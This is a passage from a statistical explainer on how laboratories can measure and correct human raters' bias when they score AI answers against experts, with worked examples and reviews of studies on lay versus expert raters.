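| 4 | 0.79 (50) | 0.79 (50) | 0.79 (50) |
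| 5 | 0.64 (40) | 0.66 (35) | 0.75 (20) |
| 7 | 0.51 (28) | 0.59 (17) | Too expensive |
| 10 | 0.43 (20) | 0.70 (5) | Too expensive |

When training a rater costs a moderate amount, seven raters are best, because training ten leaves too little money for ratings. When training is expensive, changing the number of raters barely improves the estimate, and the laboratory needs a larger budget to improve it substantially.

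### Giving each answer to part of the pool

If the laboratory hires ten raters, it can keep all 50 answers and send each one to four raters chosen at random, instead of having all ten score the same 20 answers. This *planned missing data* design still takes 200 ratings, or 20 per rater. Any two raters share six or seven answers on average, which links their scores.

Keeping all 50 answers helps if the conclusion is meant to cover other answers too. If a quarter of the error variance comes from errors common to all raters or from noise in the expert's scores, the standard error of the shared bias is 0.23 with 50 answers and 0.29 with 20. But the expert has to score 50 answers instead of 20.

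In the 2022 study, ten Hove and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam simulated such designs. They started with two, five or ten raters who scored every pupil in 20 or 40 school classes. Having few raters was the main cause of poor reliability estimates, and the numbers of pupils and classes mattered much less. The researchers then took the worst case, in which two raters scored all 200 pupils, and instead assigned each pupil to two or three raters drawn at random from a pool of five or ten. With two ratings per pupil, this required no extra ratings and reduced each rater's workload from 200 pupils to 80 or 40. The reliability estimates became less biased, and their 95% intervals had the right coverage. Using a pool of ten instead of five made little difference, but a third rating per pupil helped considerably. The estimated agreement about class averages was still too low.

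In the 2025 study, Ten Hove and colleagues compared ways of analysing such incomplete data by simulating pools of three, five or ten raters, with two or three ratings for each of 30 or 200 people. They prefer a mixed-effects model fitted by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the variance components that make the observed scores most probable. They combine it with *Monte Carlo* intervals, for which the computer draws thousands of plausible sets of variance components, calculates the reliability for each, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. This method gave accurate reliability estimates in every condition, but its intervals were too narrow in some designs where most ratings were missing. It took seconds, while a Bayesian analysis took about a minute.

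A method can estimate reliability well but leniency poorly. When raters differed very little, the preferred method overestimated the leniency variance by up to 200%, even with ten raters. This barely affected the reliability coefficients, because the people being rated differed much more than the raters did. The running example may have the same problem, since its leniency variance is only 4% of the variance in quality. A decision study based on such an overestimate would exaggerate the benefit of hiring more raters.

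The 2025 study also tested a design in which one person rates everyone and the others rate only some. The results hardly changed, but this person came from the same population as the other raters. Ten Hove and colleagues say that using an expert in this role is a different problem, which their simulations don't cover.

*Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs* (Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove) compares ways to divide a fixed budget of 384 ratings. The ratings were for a planned study of a risk assessment for young offenders, in which a single assessment takes several working days. Teams of two or four raters per offender gave slightly narrower intervals for reliability than teams of eight (0.20 against 0.23). Neither the number of offenders per rater nor the overlap between teams made a noticeable difference. But no rater assessed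 more than eight offenders, so every design had at least 48 raters. The results therefore don't show that the number of raters is unimportant for a laboratory with only four. The comparison also left out the cost of recruiting and training.

### Why AI benchmarks can need a different split

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, examines a similar question for AI benchmarks, which compare models against people's ratings. It simulates two models, A and B. For each item, the program draws a probability for every possible label from distributions fitted to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. The simulated people and model A choose labels with these probabilities. Model B's probabilities are mixed with 10% to 40% noise, so a good benchmark should show that A is closer to the people than B is.

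The simulations varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000, the number per item from 1 to 500, and the measure of success. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to distinguish the models on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five ratings per item are often too few. They recommend spending more on items if the aim is to match the majority vote. More ratings per item are better for matching the whole range of opinion, because three ratings are too few to show reliably whether people are split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

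These numbers don't apply to estimating rater bias. Pandita and colleagues drew every rating independently, so no simulated person was consistently generous or harsh. Ten ratings for each of 100 items could come from the same ten people or from 1,000 different ones, and the simulation's results would be the same. But with the variances of the running example, the half-width for the shared bias would be 0.33 with ten people and 0.13 with 1,000. The benchmark studies also treat people's ratings as correct, so their budget includes no experts, and a model looks better if it copies a bias shared by all raters.

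*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by some of the same researchers, uses real ratings from 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations. When the simulation tracked individual raters, the best design for comparing distributions of opinion with 1,000 ratings changed from 40 ratings per item to 100. For toxic comments, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, the budget needed to compare majority votes rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. As in the decision study, accounting for consistent differences between people increased the number of raters or ratings needed.

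Other work on comparing systems favours more items over more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for large budgets, under particular assumptions about comparisons between two options. This makes sense for rankings, because a rater's overall generosity hardly affects them, but in a study of rater bias the laboratory wants to measure that generosity.

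### Dividing the experts' time

Experts are usually the most expensive people in the study. Suppose the laboratory can afford 100 expert scores, and the experts stand for a wider population of experts. As before, let their leniencies have a variance of 0.16 and the noise in their single scores a variance of 0.6. Errors common to all raters have a variance of 0.4. The table shows how much the experts and the choice of answers add to the standard error of the shared bias:

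| Use of 100 expert scores | Different answers | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One expert scores 100 answers | 100 | 0.41 |
| Two experts score the same 50 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Two experts score 50 different answers each | 100 | 0.30 |
| Four experts score the same 25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Four experts score 25 different answers each | 100 | 0.22 |

The number of experts matters most, and much more than whether they score the same answers. Scoring 100 answers also takes more of the raters' time than scoring 25.

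Having a second expert score the same answers is more useful for measuring how far the experts differ. If two experts score 50 different answers each, the laboratory can compare them only indirectly, by checking whether its raters look more generous against one expert than against the other. With four raters, this comparison has a typical chance error of 0.26 points. If both experts score the same 50 answers, the error is 0.15, and the laboratory can also see which answers the experts disagree about. A sensible compromise is to have all the experts score a small common set and divide the remaining answers among them.

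If one particular expert is the standard, the laboratory should instead spend the money on more answers from that expert.

### Random or difficult answers

The bias that raters share depends on the mix of answers. If the expert judges only difficult answers, which reveal more mistakes, the resulting estimate of that bias won't apply to ordinary ones.

It can still concentrate on difficult answers if it selects at random within groups and weights each group by its true share. Suppose it has thousands of answers in the same proportions as in the example with fluent but bad answers. The raters accept 70% and reject 30%, and the expert has time for 50. In a simple random sample, the standard error of the bias is 0.065. If the expert instead judges 45 random accepted answers and 5 random rejected ones, it falls to about 0.052. The raters' mistakes are all among the accepted answers, so judging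 more of those is a better use of the expert's time. The estimated bias is

0.7 × bias on accepted answers + 0.3 × bias on rejected answers

The five rejected answers check whether the raters also reject good ones, though five would reveal this mistake only if it were common. The laboratory should choose the groups before it sees the expert's verdicts and record each answer's probability of being selected, which it needs to calculate the weights.

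### When only three raters exist

Sometimes no other raters are available, for instance because the answers are in a rare language or the work requires a security clearance. The simplest solution is to limit the claim to these three raters. If they score 50 answers each, with the same noise as in the running example, the half-width for their average bias is about 0.3 points. More answers do help here, since four times as many would halve it.

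If the laboratory wants to make the wider claim, it should report the smallest bias that its study could reliably detect. A common standard is the true bias that would give a statistically significant result in 80% of such studies:

| Design | Half-width | Smallest bias detected in 80% of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, 50 answers each | 1.23 | 1.6 |
| 4 raters, 50 answers each | 0.79 | 1.1 |
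| 10 raters, 20 answers each | 0.43 | 0.6 |

With three raters, even an unlimited number of answers would only lower the 1.6 to 1.3. A study with three raters and 50 answers would miss a shared bias of one point more than half the time, so a finding of no significant bias would be weak evidence that raters are accurate.

*Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Cassese and colleagues, 2025) provides a free app that calculates how many raters and participants a study needs to show that reliability exceeds a chosen value. The user must supply the ratio of leniency variance to noise variance, which is 0.04 in the running example. But reliability leaves out the bias that raters share, so a study of the recommended size may still be far too small to detect that bias.

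The laboratory should calculate the smallest detectable bias before collecting the ratings. It should use variances from a pilot or from earlier raters, because the spread of only three raters' means depends too much on chance.

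## What have comparisons of human raters with experts or known answers found?

Measuring bias requires raters and experts to score the same AI answers on the same scale, and few studies do this. Many report only agreement, which doesn't show whether raters score too high or too low. Others report only which answers people prefer, without a right answer to compare against. Most studies that do show the direction of bias find that people rate AI answers too generously when the mistakes are hard to see. On some tasks, though, non-experts are harsher than experts.

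In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations that crowdworkers had already scored. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations, and they ranked the translation systems quite differently from the crowdworkers. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertively AI answers were worded and found that crowdworkers noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive answers.

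### Wrong answers that look right

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. About half of the freelancers received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

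GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Participants scored 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer kept rising during the online research, even on the 12 questions it got wrong. The research still helped somewhat, because the odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong.

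Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. Finding no contradiction is good evidence that GPT-4 was right only if their search would probably have found one had it been wrong. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment can't establish this, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. People who hadn't seen it might have found the same misleading web pages and reached the same wrong conclusion.

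The analysis used a mixed-effects model that treated both participants and questions as random. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.29 across participants and 0.85 across questions. If the 12 wrongly answered questions vary as much as the rest, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 0.85/√12 = 0.25 to an average over them, and the choice of participants contributes 0.29/√106 = 0.03. The result should therefore hold for other freelancers like these, but it is much less certain for other questions.

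In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered similar questions after chatting freely with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it 69%. Showing people AI-written arguments for both options raised their score to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the study's conversations about questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people answered the questions they knew and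 accepted the model's answer on the others.

A person who defers to a model on the questions they can't answer can score higher than either would alone, without detecting any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. By deferring on those questions, the person scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. If the model later becomes able to answer every question the person can, the person no longer improves on the model's score.

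The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, because difficult questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The statistical test also treated the conversations as independent, although one person could contribute several. On the study's other task, answering questions about long stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Participants had five minutes and couldn't read the whole story, so they rarely knew an answer in advance and the strategy would not have helped.

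Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found similar trust in medical answers. Four physicians judged whether AI answers to 150 patients' questions were accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers that doctors had written on a medical website. In each of three experiments, about 100 members of the public read ten of these 90 answers.

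When the source was hidden, participants rated accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than doctors' answers, and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They could not tell whether a doctor or AI had written an answer, guessing correctly 50% to 53% of the time. The researchers used a hierarchical model to account for each person's repeated ratings, so the finding should apply to similar members of the public.

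The size of the error is harder to determine because the four physicians judged the accuracy of only the AI answers, leaving no such verdict on the doctors' answers for comparison. Experts in the study, like the public, found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', so some of the public's preference may have been justified. The "low accuracy" category was also broad enough to include an answer that one physician called accurate and the other three called "maybe".

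### One false claim in a mostly true text

A summary is *faithful* only if its source supports everything in it, so a single unsupported sentence should make it fail. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this rule or accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

The researchers used four existing datasets, which contain one verdict for each summary but none for single sentences. They therefore had five language models judge every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and combined these verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the strict rule, so a summary with verdicts of 1, 1 and 0 gets a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary gets 0.67. People who follow the strict rule should agree better with the minimum than with the mean.

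Mistakes by the AI judges could distort this comparison. If a judge wrongly rejects one sentence of a faithful three-sentence summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 1 to 0.67. Such mistakes therefore weaken the correlation with the minimum more than the correlation with the mean, and could make strict raters look as if they were averaging.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the judge's error rate is below a threshold. With a perfect judge, strict raters' verdicts equal the minimum, so their correlation with the minimum is 1 and their correlation with the mean is lower. As the judge gets worse, the correlation with the minimum falls faster, and the threshold is the error rate at which the two correlations are equal. It depends on how long the summaries are and how many sentences are faithful. The threshold is 17.5% of sentences for the dataset AggreFact-CNN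 and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the correlation with the minimum stays higher as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The proof assumes that the judge errs equally often on faithful and unfaithful sentences, and that its errors on different sentences are independent.

The researchers labelled the sentences of 100 summaries themselves and found every judge's error rate below the threshold. This check is weak for AggreFact-Other because only 28 sentences were usable. The worst judge got eight of them wrong (28.6%), and a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from 15% to 47%, so its upper end is well above the threshold.

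The next table gives the correlations for the largest judge. It also shows how often all five judges rejected at least one sentence of a summary labelled faithful and, in a sample of the rejected sentences, how many a researcher confirmed as unfaithful.

| Dataset | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Accepted summaries with a sentence that all judges rejected | Confirmed as unfaithful |
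|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean did better with all five judges on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and with three of the five on the other two datasets. But a small gap doesn't show that raters were strict. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher when 60% of the verdicts came from averaging.

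The two clearest results also have weaknesses. HaluEval treated published summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones, so its labels record how each summary was made rather than a rater's judgement. In AggreFact-Other, only 4% of the sampled texts contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences according to the researchers' own labels, and only such texts can show a difference between averaging and the strict rule.

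The check of rejected sentences is more direct evidence that people accept texts with false claims. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough minimum for the share of accepted summaries that contain false claims, about 2% in AggreFact-CNN and 30% in AggreFact-Other. It is a minimum because it leaves out every false sentence that at least one of the five judges accepted. But the researcher labelled only sentences that all five judges had rejected, which may have made the researcher more likely to agree with them. Nobody examined the summaries that raters had rejected, so the average signed error remains unknown.

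Why raters accept these summaries is also uncertain. Random slips can't explain the correlations, because reversing a fixed share of verdicts at random weakens both by the same factor. But raters might apply the strict rule and overlook some false sentences. Suppose they overlook each false sentence half the time, and each summary has three sentences, each with an 80% chance of being faithful. Even with a perfect judge, their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.63 with the mean and 0.62 with the minimum. Explaining the rule again would help raters who average but not those who overlook mistakes. Asking for a verdict on each sentence should help both.

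Experts may make the same error. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis within single sentences, splitting each into separate claims. One of the two datasets, TofuEval, contains 4,903 expert-labelled sentences. The mean again had the higher correlation for every judge, although the researchers acknowledge that errors in splitting or checking the claims could explain part of this. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that the experts had accepted. A researcher reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed a false claim in four, which suggests that at least about 5% of the accepted sentences contain one. A laboratory that used such labels as its expert reference would underestimate its raters' bias.

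### Which behaviours do lay raters miss?

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people who had described a personal problem on Reddit. A reply can soothe the person, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the person's own account, for example by agreeing that a friend is to blame. Endorsement feels supportive but may strengthen a mistaken view.

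In a study by Chi and colleagues, two clinically trained raters independently recorded which behaviours were present in 60 replies. The study also recruited 94 American adults without such training, about three for each reply. It compared the majority verdict of these lay raters with the experts' verdict in cases where both experts agreed. The first two columns below come from the study, and the other two are calculated using the signal detection formulas introduced earlier.

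| Behaviour | Reported when present | Reported when absent | d′ (ability) | c (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | +0.20 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | +0.41 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters have particular difficulty identifying endorsement. The raters missed 40% of it, but d′ is almost the same for all three behaviours, which suggests that the majority vote could distinguish endorsement from its absence about as well as it could for soothing. However, the raters' threshold for reporting a behaviour was low for soothing and high for endorsement. In the AI replies the study analysed, soothing behaviours were present 80% to 93% of the time and endorsing ones 19% to 40%, so raters may have reported what they expected to see.

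These figures are imprecise. The 60% comes from 18 of 30 cases, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent, although several can come from the same reply and the same three raters.

Individual lay raters agreed much less about endorsement than about the other behaviours, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing. The experts also agreed less about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Comparing lay raters with the experts only on cases where both experts agreed leaves out the most doubtful cases, on which the lay raters would probably have done worse.

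The study had enough lay raters that the overall pattern should apply to similar people, but it provides little information about individual raters. Each person saw three replies to a single post, so raters who saw different posts had no replies in common.

An overall rating would not have revealed the problem. When Chi and colleagues told the AI to reply as a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when it replied as a therapist. Lay raters found the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, with means of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

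### When non-experts are harsher

In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and clinicians from outside the field scored answers to 25 questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. The specialists gave an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the other clinicians 3.95, a signed error of −0.37 relative to the specialists. The non-specialists gave lower scores on all four criteria, with the largest gap on reliability (−0.65) and the smallest on how easy the answers were to understand (−0.29). Perhaps they hesitated to give top marks to claims they couldn't confirm.

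The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This supports a claim about other clinicians only if the test treated each clinician, rather than each score, as one observation. The comparison also combines human and AI answers, so it doesn't show a bias against AI.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert recorded which answers contained factual errors:

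| Evaluator | Physicians' answers with errors | Chatbot's answers with errors | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5.7% | 45.7% | 40.0 |
| Advanced | 7.1% | 32.9% | 25.7 |
| Expert | 17.1% | 55.7% | 38.6 |

Both non-experts were more generous than the expert. The share of answers in which the beginner reported errors was lower than the expert's by 10 percentage points for the chatbot and 11.4 points for the physicians, so these biases nearly cancel when the beginner compares the two. The advanced evaluator was far more generous towards the chatbot than towards the physicians, so that person's biases do not cancel.

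There was only one evaluator at each level of expertise, so the results do not show that some training makes people worse at finding mistakes. The differences could reflect individual leniency rather than expertise, and another advanced evaluator might have been the strictest of the three. Still, each evaluator preferred the physicians' answer in at least 97% of cases, so the mistakes they disagreed about hardly affected the choice between answers.

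Lay people sometimes distrust AI answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted both about equally when the messages asked for general information. For messages about medical decisions, the patients rated the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy 49% of the time, against 7% for the physicians' replies. Without an expert score for each reply, we can't tell whether the patients were too harsh, too generous or right.

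### Preferences and agreement without a signed error

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design that could have measured shared bias well. Five physicians and ten lay people each rated all 90 answers that three AI models gave to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

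The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy and completeness, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice, so subtracting one group's scores from the other's would be meaningless. The physicians also found almost no invented facts, so there were few gross mistakes for lay people to miss. If both groups had scored accuracy as well, the mean signed errors of the ten lay raters would have given a usable interval for the bias of other lay people.

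*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers'. The model's advice was harder to read, so simpler language doesn't explain the preference. People may have preferred it because lawyers often present both sides and warn against certainty. Willingness to act doesn't show which advice was more accurate, so people may have been right to prefer the model's.

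Some researchers use a language model as the judge instead of an expert. According to *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay users agreed with such a judge 80% of the time on questions about diet and mental health, significantly more often than subject experts did. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, its agreement with lay users fell to 76% and its agreement with experts rose. Measuring lay raters against the original judge would have underestimated how much they differed from the experts.

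In two studies that gave AI judges detailed criteria, the judges agreed with experts more than lay raters did. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the AI judges' kappa with the average of the two experts was 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the lay raters' average scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts, crowdworkers and AI judges on 200 conversations in which people supported one another. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between experts and the AI judge, and crowdworkers were less reliable. Kappa doesn't show whether the crowdworkers rated empathy too high or too low.

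Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a description that made it sound better than it was, made it sound worse, or was accurate. People who read the flattering description expected the model's intelligence to be 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who read the unflattering one expected 4.79. This gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The description didn't affect the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5.

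The researchers assigned descriptions at random and compared people rather than single ratings, so this result should hold for similar users. If all four raters in a small pool have read the same enthusiastic announcement, its effect is part of their shared bias.

### What the studies show together

The next table covers the comparisons where readers can infer at least the direction of the raters' bias. "Generous" means that raters accepted or praised more than the reference did.

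| Study | Raters and items | Reference | Direction and size | Does it apply to new raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 freelancers, 48 questions | Known answers | Generous: confidence in wrong AI answers rose during research | Yes, for similar people; only 12 wrong answers |
| Shekar and colleagues | About 100 lay people per experiment, 90 medical answers | Four physicians' accuracy verdicts on the AI answers | Generous: inaccurate AI answers rated about as highly as doctors' | Probably, for similar people |
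| Zhang and colleagues | Existing labels in four datasets | AI judges, partly checked by the researchers | Generous: roughly 2% to 30% of accepted summaries contain a false sentence | Unknown: the analysis doesn't separate raters |
| Chi and colleagues | 94 lay people, 60 replies | Two clinically trained raters | Missed 40% of endorsement; reported soothing in 41% of cases without it | Probably, but the interval is too narrow |
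| *When AI speaks like a specialist* | Non-specialist clinicians, answers to 25 questions | Specialists | Harsh: −0.37 on a five-point scale | Only if the test counted clinicians, not scores |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | One beginner and one advanced evaluator, 70 chatbot answers | One expert | Generous: found errors in 10 and 23 percentage points fewer answers | No |

Raters were too generous in the studies where they lacked the knowledge or patience to find mistakes in fluent text. Experienced programmers in the CriticGPT study also missed many of the bugs that others had planted. Raters in the bowel disease study were too harsh, perhaps because they were clinicians who knew enough to be cautious about claims outside their field. In the emotional support study, the same raters were too generous when looking for some behaviours and too harsh when looking for others.

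These results don't give a typical size for raters' bias. The studies use different scales, and the rates at which people miss errors depend on which errors the researchers included. Even on a common scale, an average would mix lay people with doctors and visible mistakes with hidden ones. A laboratory therefore can't take a correction for its own raters from these studies, but it can use them to decide which answers to check first, namely the fluent, plausible ones its raters accepted.

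## Can an estimated bias be used to correct other ratings?

Suppose raters A to D score 1,000 new answers, and the laboratory averages their four scores for each one. The mean for all 1,000 is 7.0. The expert scores a random 50 of them, and on those 50 the raters' scores are on average 0.8 points higher than hers. The simplest correction subtracts this bias from the mean, which gives 7.0 − 0.8 = 6.2.

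Subtracting the estimated bias from every score corrects the mean but not the individual scores. If the laboratory subtracted 0.8, a fluent bad answer would still score too high, some good answers would now score too low, and the ranking of the answers would stay the same.

### An interval for the corrected mean

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, put a confidence interval around this kind of estimate. They had machine-learning predictions in mind, such as guesses from satellite images about which parts of the Amazon have lost their forest. A researcher has predictions for everything and reliable measurements for a small sample. Here the raters' scores take the place of the predictions, and the expert's scores take the place of the measurements. The 95% interval is

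corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(E/n + R/M)

where n is the number of answers the expert scored, M is the number of other answers, E is the variance of the signed errors and R is the variance of the raters' scores.

Single ratings have a noise variance of 4, so the average of four raters has a noise variance of 1, and E is 1, if the raters share no errors on particular answers. Adding the variance of 4 in the answers' quality makes R 5. With 50 expert scores and about 1,000 others, the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.31, and the interval runs from 5.9 to 6.5. The expert's 50 scores alone would give a half-width of 0.55, and she would need to score about 160 answers to match the corrected mean's precision. In the Amazon example, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 21 field measurements to show that forest had disappeared, compared with 35 without the predictions.

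Noisy raters can make the result worse than using no raters at all. If only one of the four scores each answer, E rises to about 4.2 and the half-width to 0.59, which is wider than the expert's own 0.55. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight λ:

estimate = expert's mean on the sample + λ × (raters' mean on the rest − raters' mean on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the raters. Suppose that on the 50 answers the raters' mean is 6.9 and the expert's is 6.1. The original method gives 6.1 + (7.0 − 6.9) = 6.2. The data determine the best weight, which is lower when the raters are noisier:

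| Raters per answer | Expert's 50 scores alone | Original method | Best weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.55 | ±0.59 | 0.47 | ±0.41 |
| 4 | ±0.55 | ±0.31 | 0.76 | ±0.27 |

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 applies these methods to AI judges and treats ordinary human labels as the truth. (*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the human labels are noisy too.) The algebra is the same when people are the judges and an expert supplies the truth. But one AI judge can score everything, whereas a laboratory's raters change over time.

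### The same raters or new ones

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that a single fixed rule makes all the predictions. Four people who score everything come close to such a rule. Their average leniency is part of both the 7.0 and the 0.8, so it cancels when the laboratory subtracts 0.8 from 7.0. So it doesn't matter whether A to D are typical of other raters, and a small pool does little harm.

Now suppose the laboratory measured the bias of A to D but hires four new people to score the 1,000 answers. The new raters' leniency is in the mean, and the old raters' leniency is in the correction. The leniency variance of 0.167 now enters twice, as 0.167/4 for each group:

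| Who scores the 1,000 answers | Variance of the corrected mean | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| Four new raters, corrected with the bias of A to D | 0.025 + 0.042 + 0.042 = 0.109 | 0.65 |
| Four new raters who also score the expert's 50 answers | 0.025 | 0.31 |

The 0.65 is too optimistic because it is calculated as if the leniency variance were known, but the laboratory estimated it from four people. More expert scores would barely narrow the interval, since the two leniency terms alone give a half-width of 0.57. A much easier solution, shown in the last row, is to have the new raters score the same 50 answers as the expert and calculate a correction from their own scores. The expert's 50 scores remain valid whoever the raters are, so this takes 200 ratings and none of the expert's time.

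The correction can also be wrong if the same four people divide the work unequally. Suppose each of the 1,000 answers goes to one rater, and A, who works fastest, rates 70% of them while the others rate 10% each. The average bias across the answers is then 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.7) = 1.16, so subtracting the unweighted average of 0.8 leaves the mean 0.36 too high. The laboratory should weight each rater's bias by that rater's share of the answers.

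The correction cancels the raters' leniency but leaves the expert's own leniency in the corrected mean. If she represents experts in general, whose leniencies we earlier assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the corrected mean rises from 0.16 to 0.43.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose raters accept 70% of a set of answers. On answers that an expert has judged, they accepted 90% of the good ones and rejected 60% of the bad ones, so they accepted 40% of the bad ones. If g is the true share of good answers, then

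0.70 = 0.90 × g + 0.40 × (1 − g)

and g is 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In general,

true rate = (observed rate − share of bad answers accepted) / J

where J is the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted, here 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. This difference is known as *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses.

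Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of 3 percentage points in the observed rate becomes 6 points in the result when J = 0.5, and 30 points when J = 0.1. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the raters had accepted only 35% of the answers, it would give a true rate of −10%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate is always less precise than prediction-powered inference when both use the same random sample of expert verdicts. The next table gives half-widths in percentage points, calculated from the paper's variance formulas for 100 expert verdicts, 1,000 further rater verdicts and a true rate of 60%.

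| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 97 | 13 | 10 |

The 100 expert verdicts alone give a half-width of 10 points, so in three of the four rows the laboratory would do better to ignore its raters than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI judges. The paper shortens the interval somewhat by choosing how many good and how many bad answers go into the expert's sample, but this can't compensate for raters who are close to guessing.

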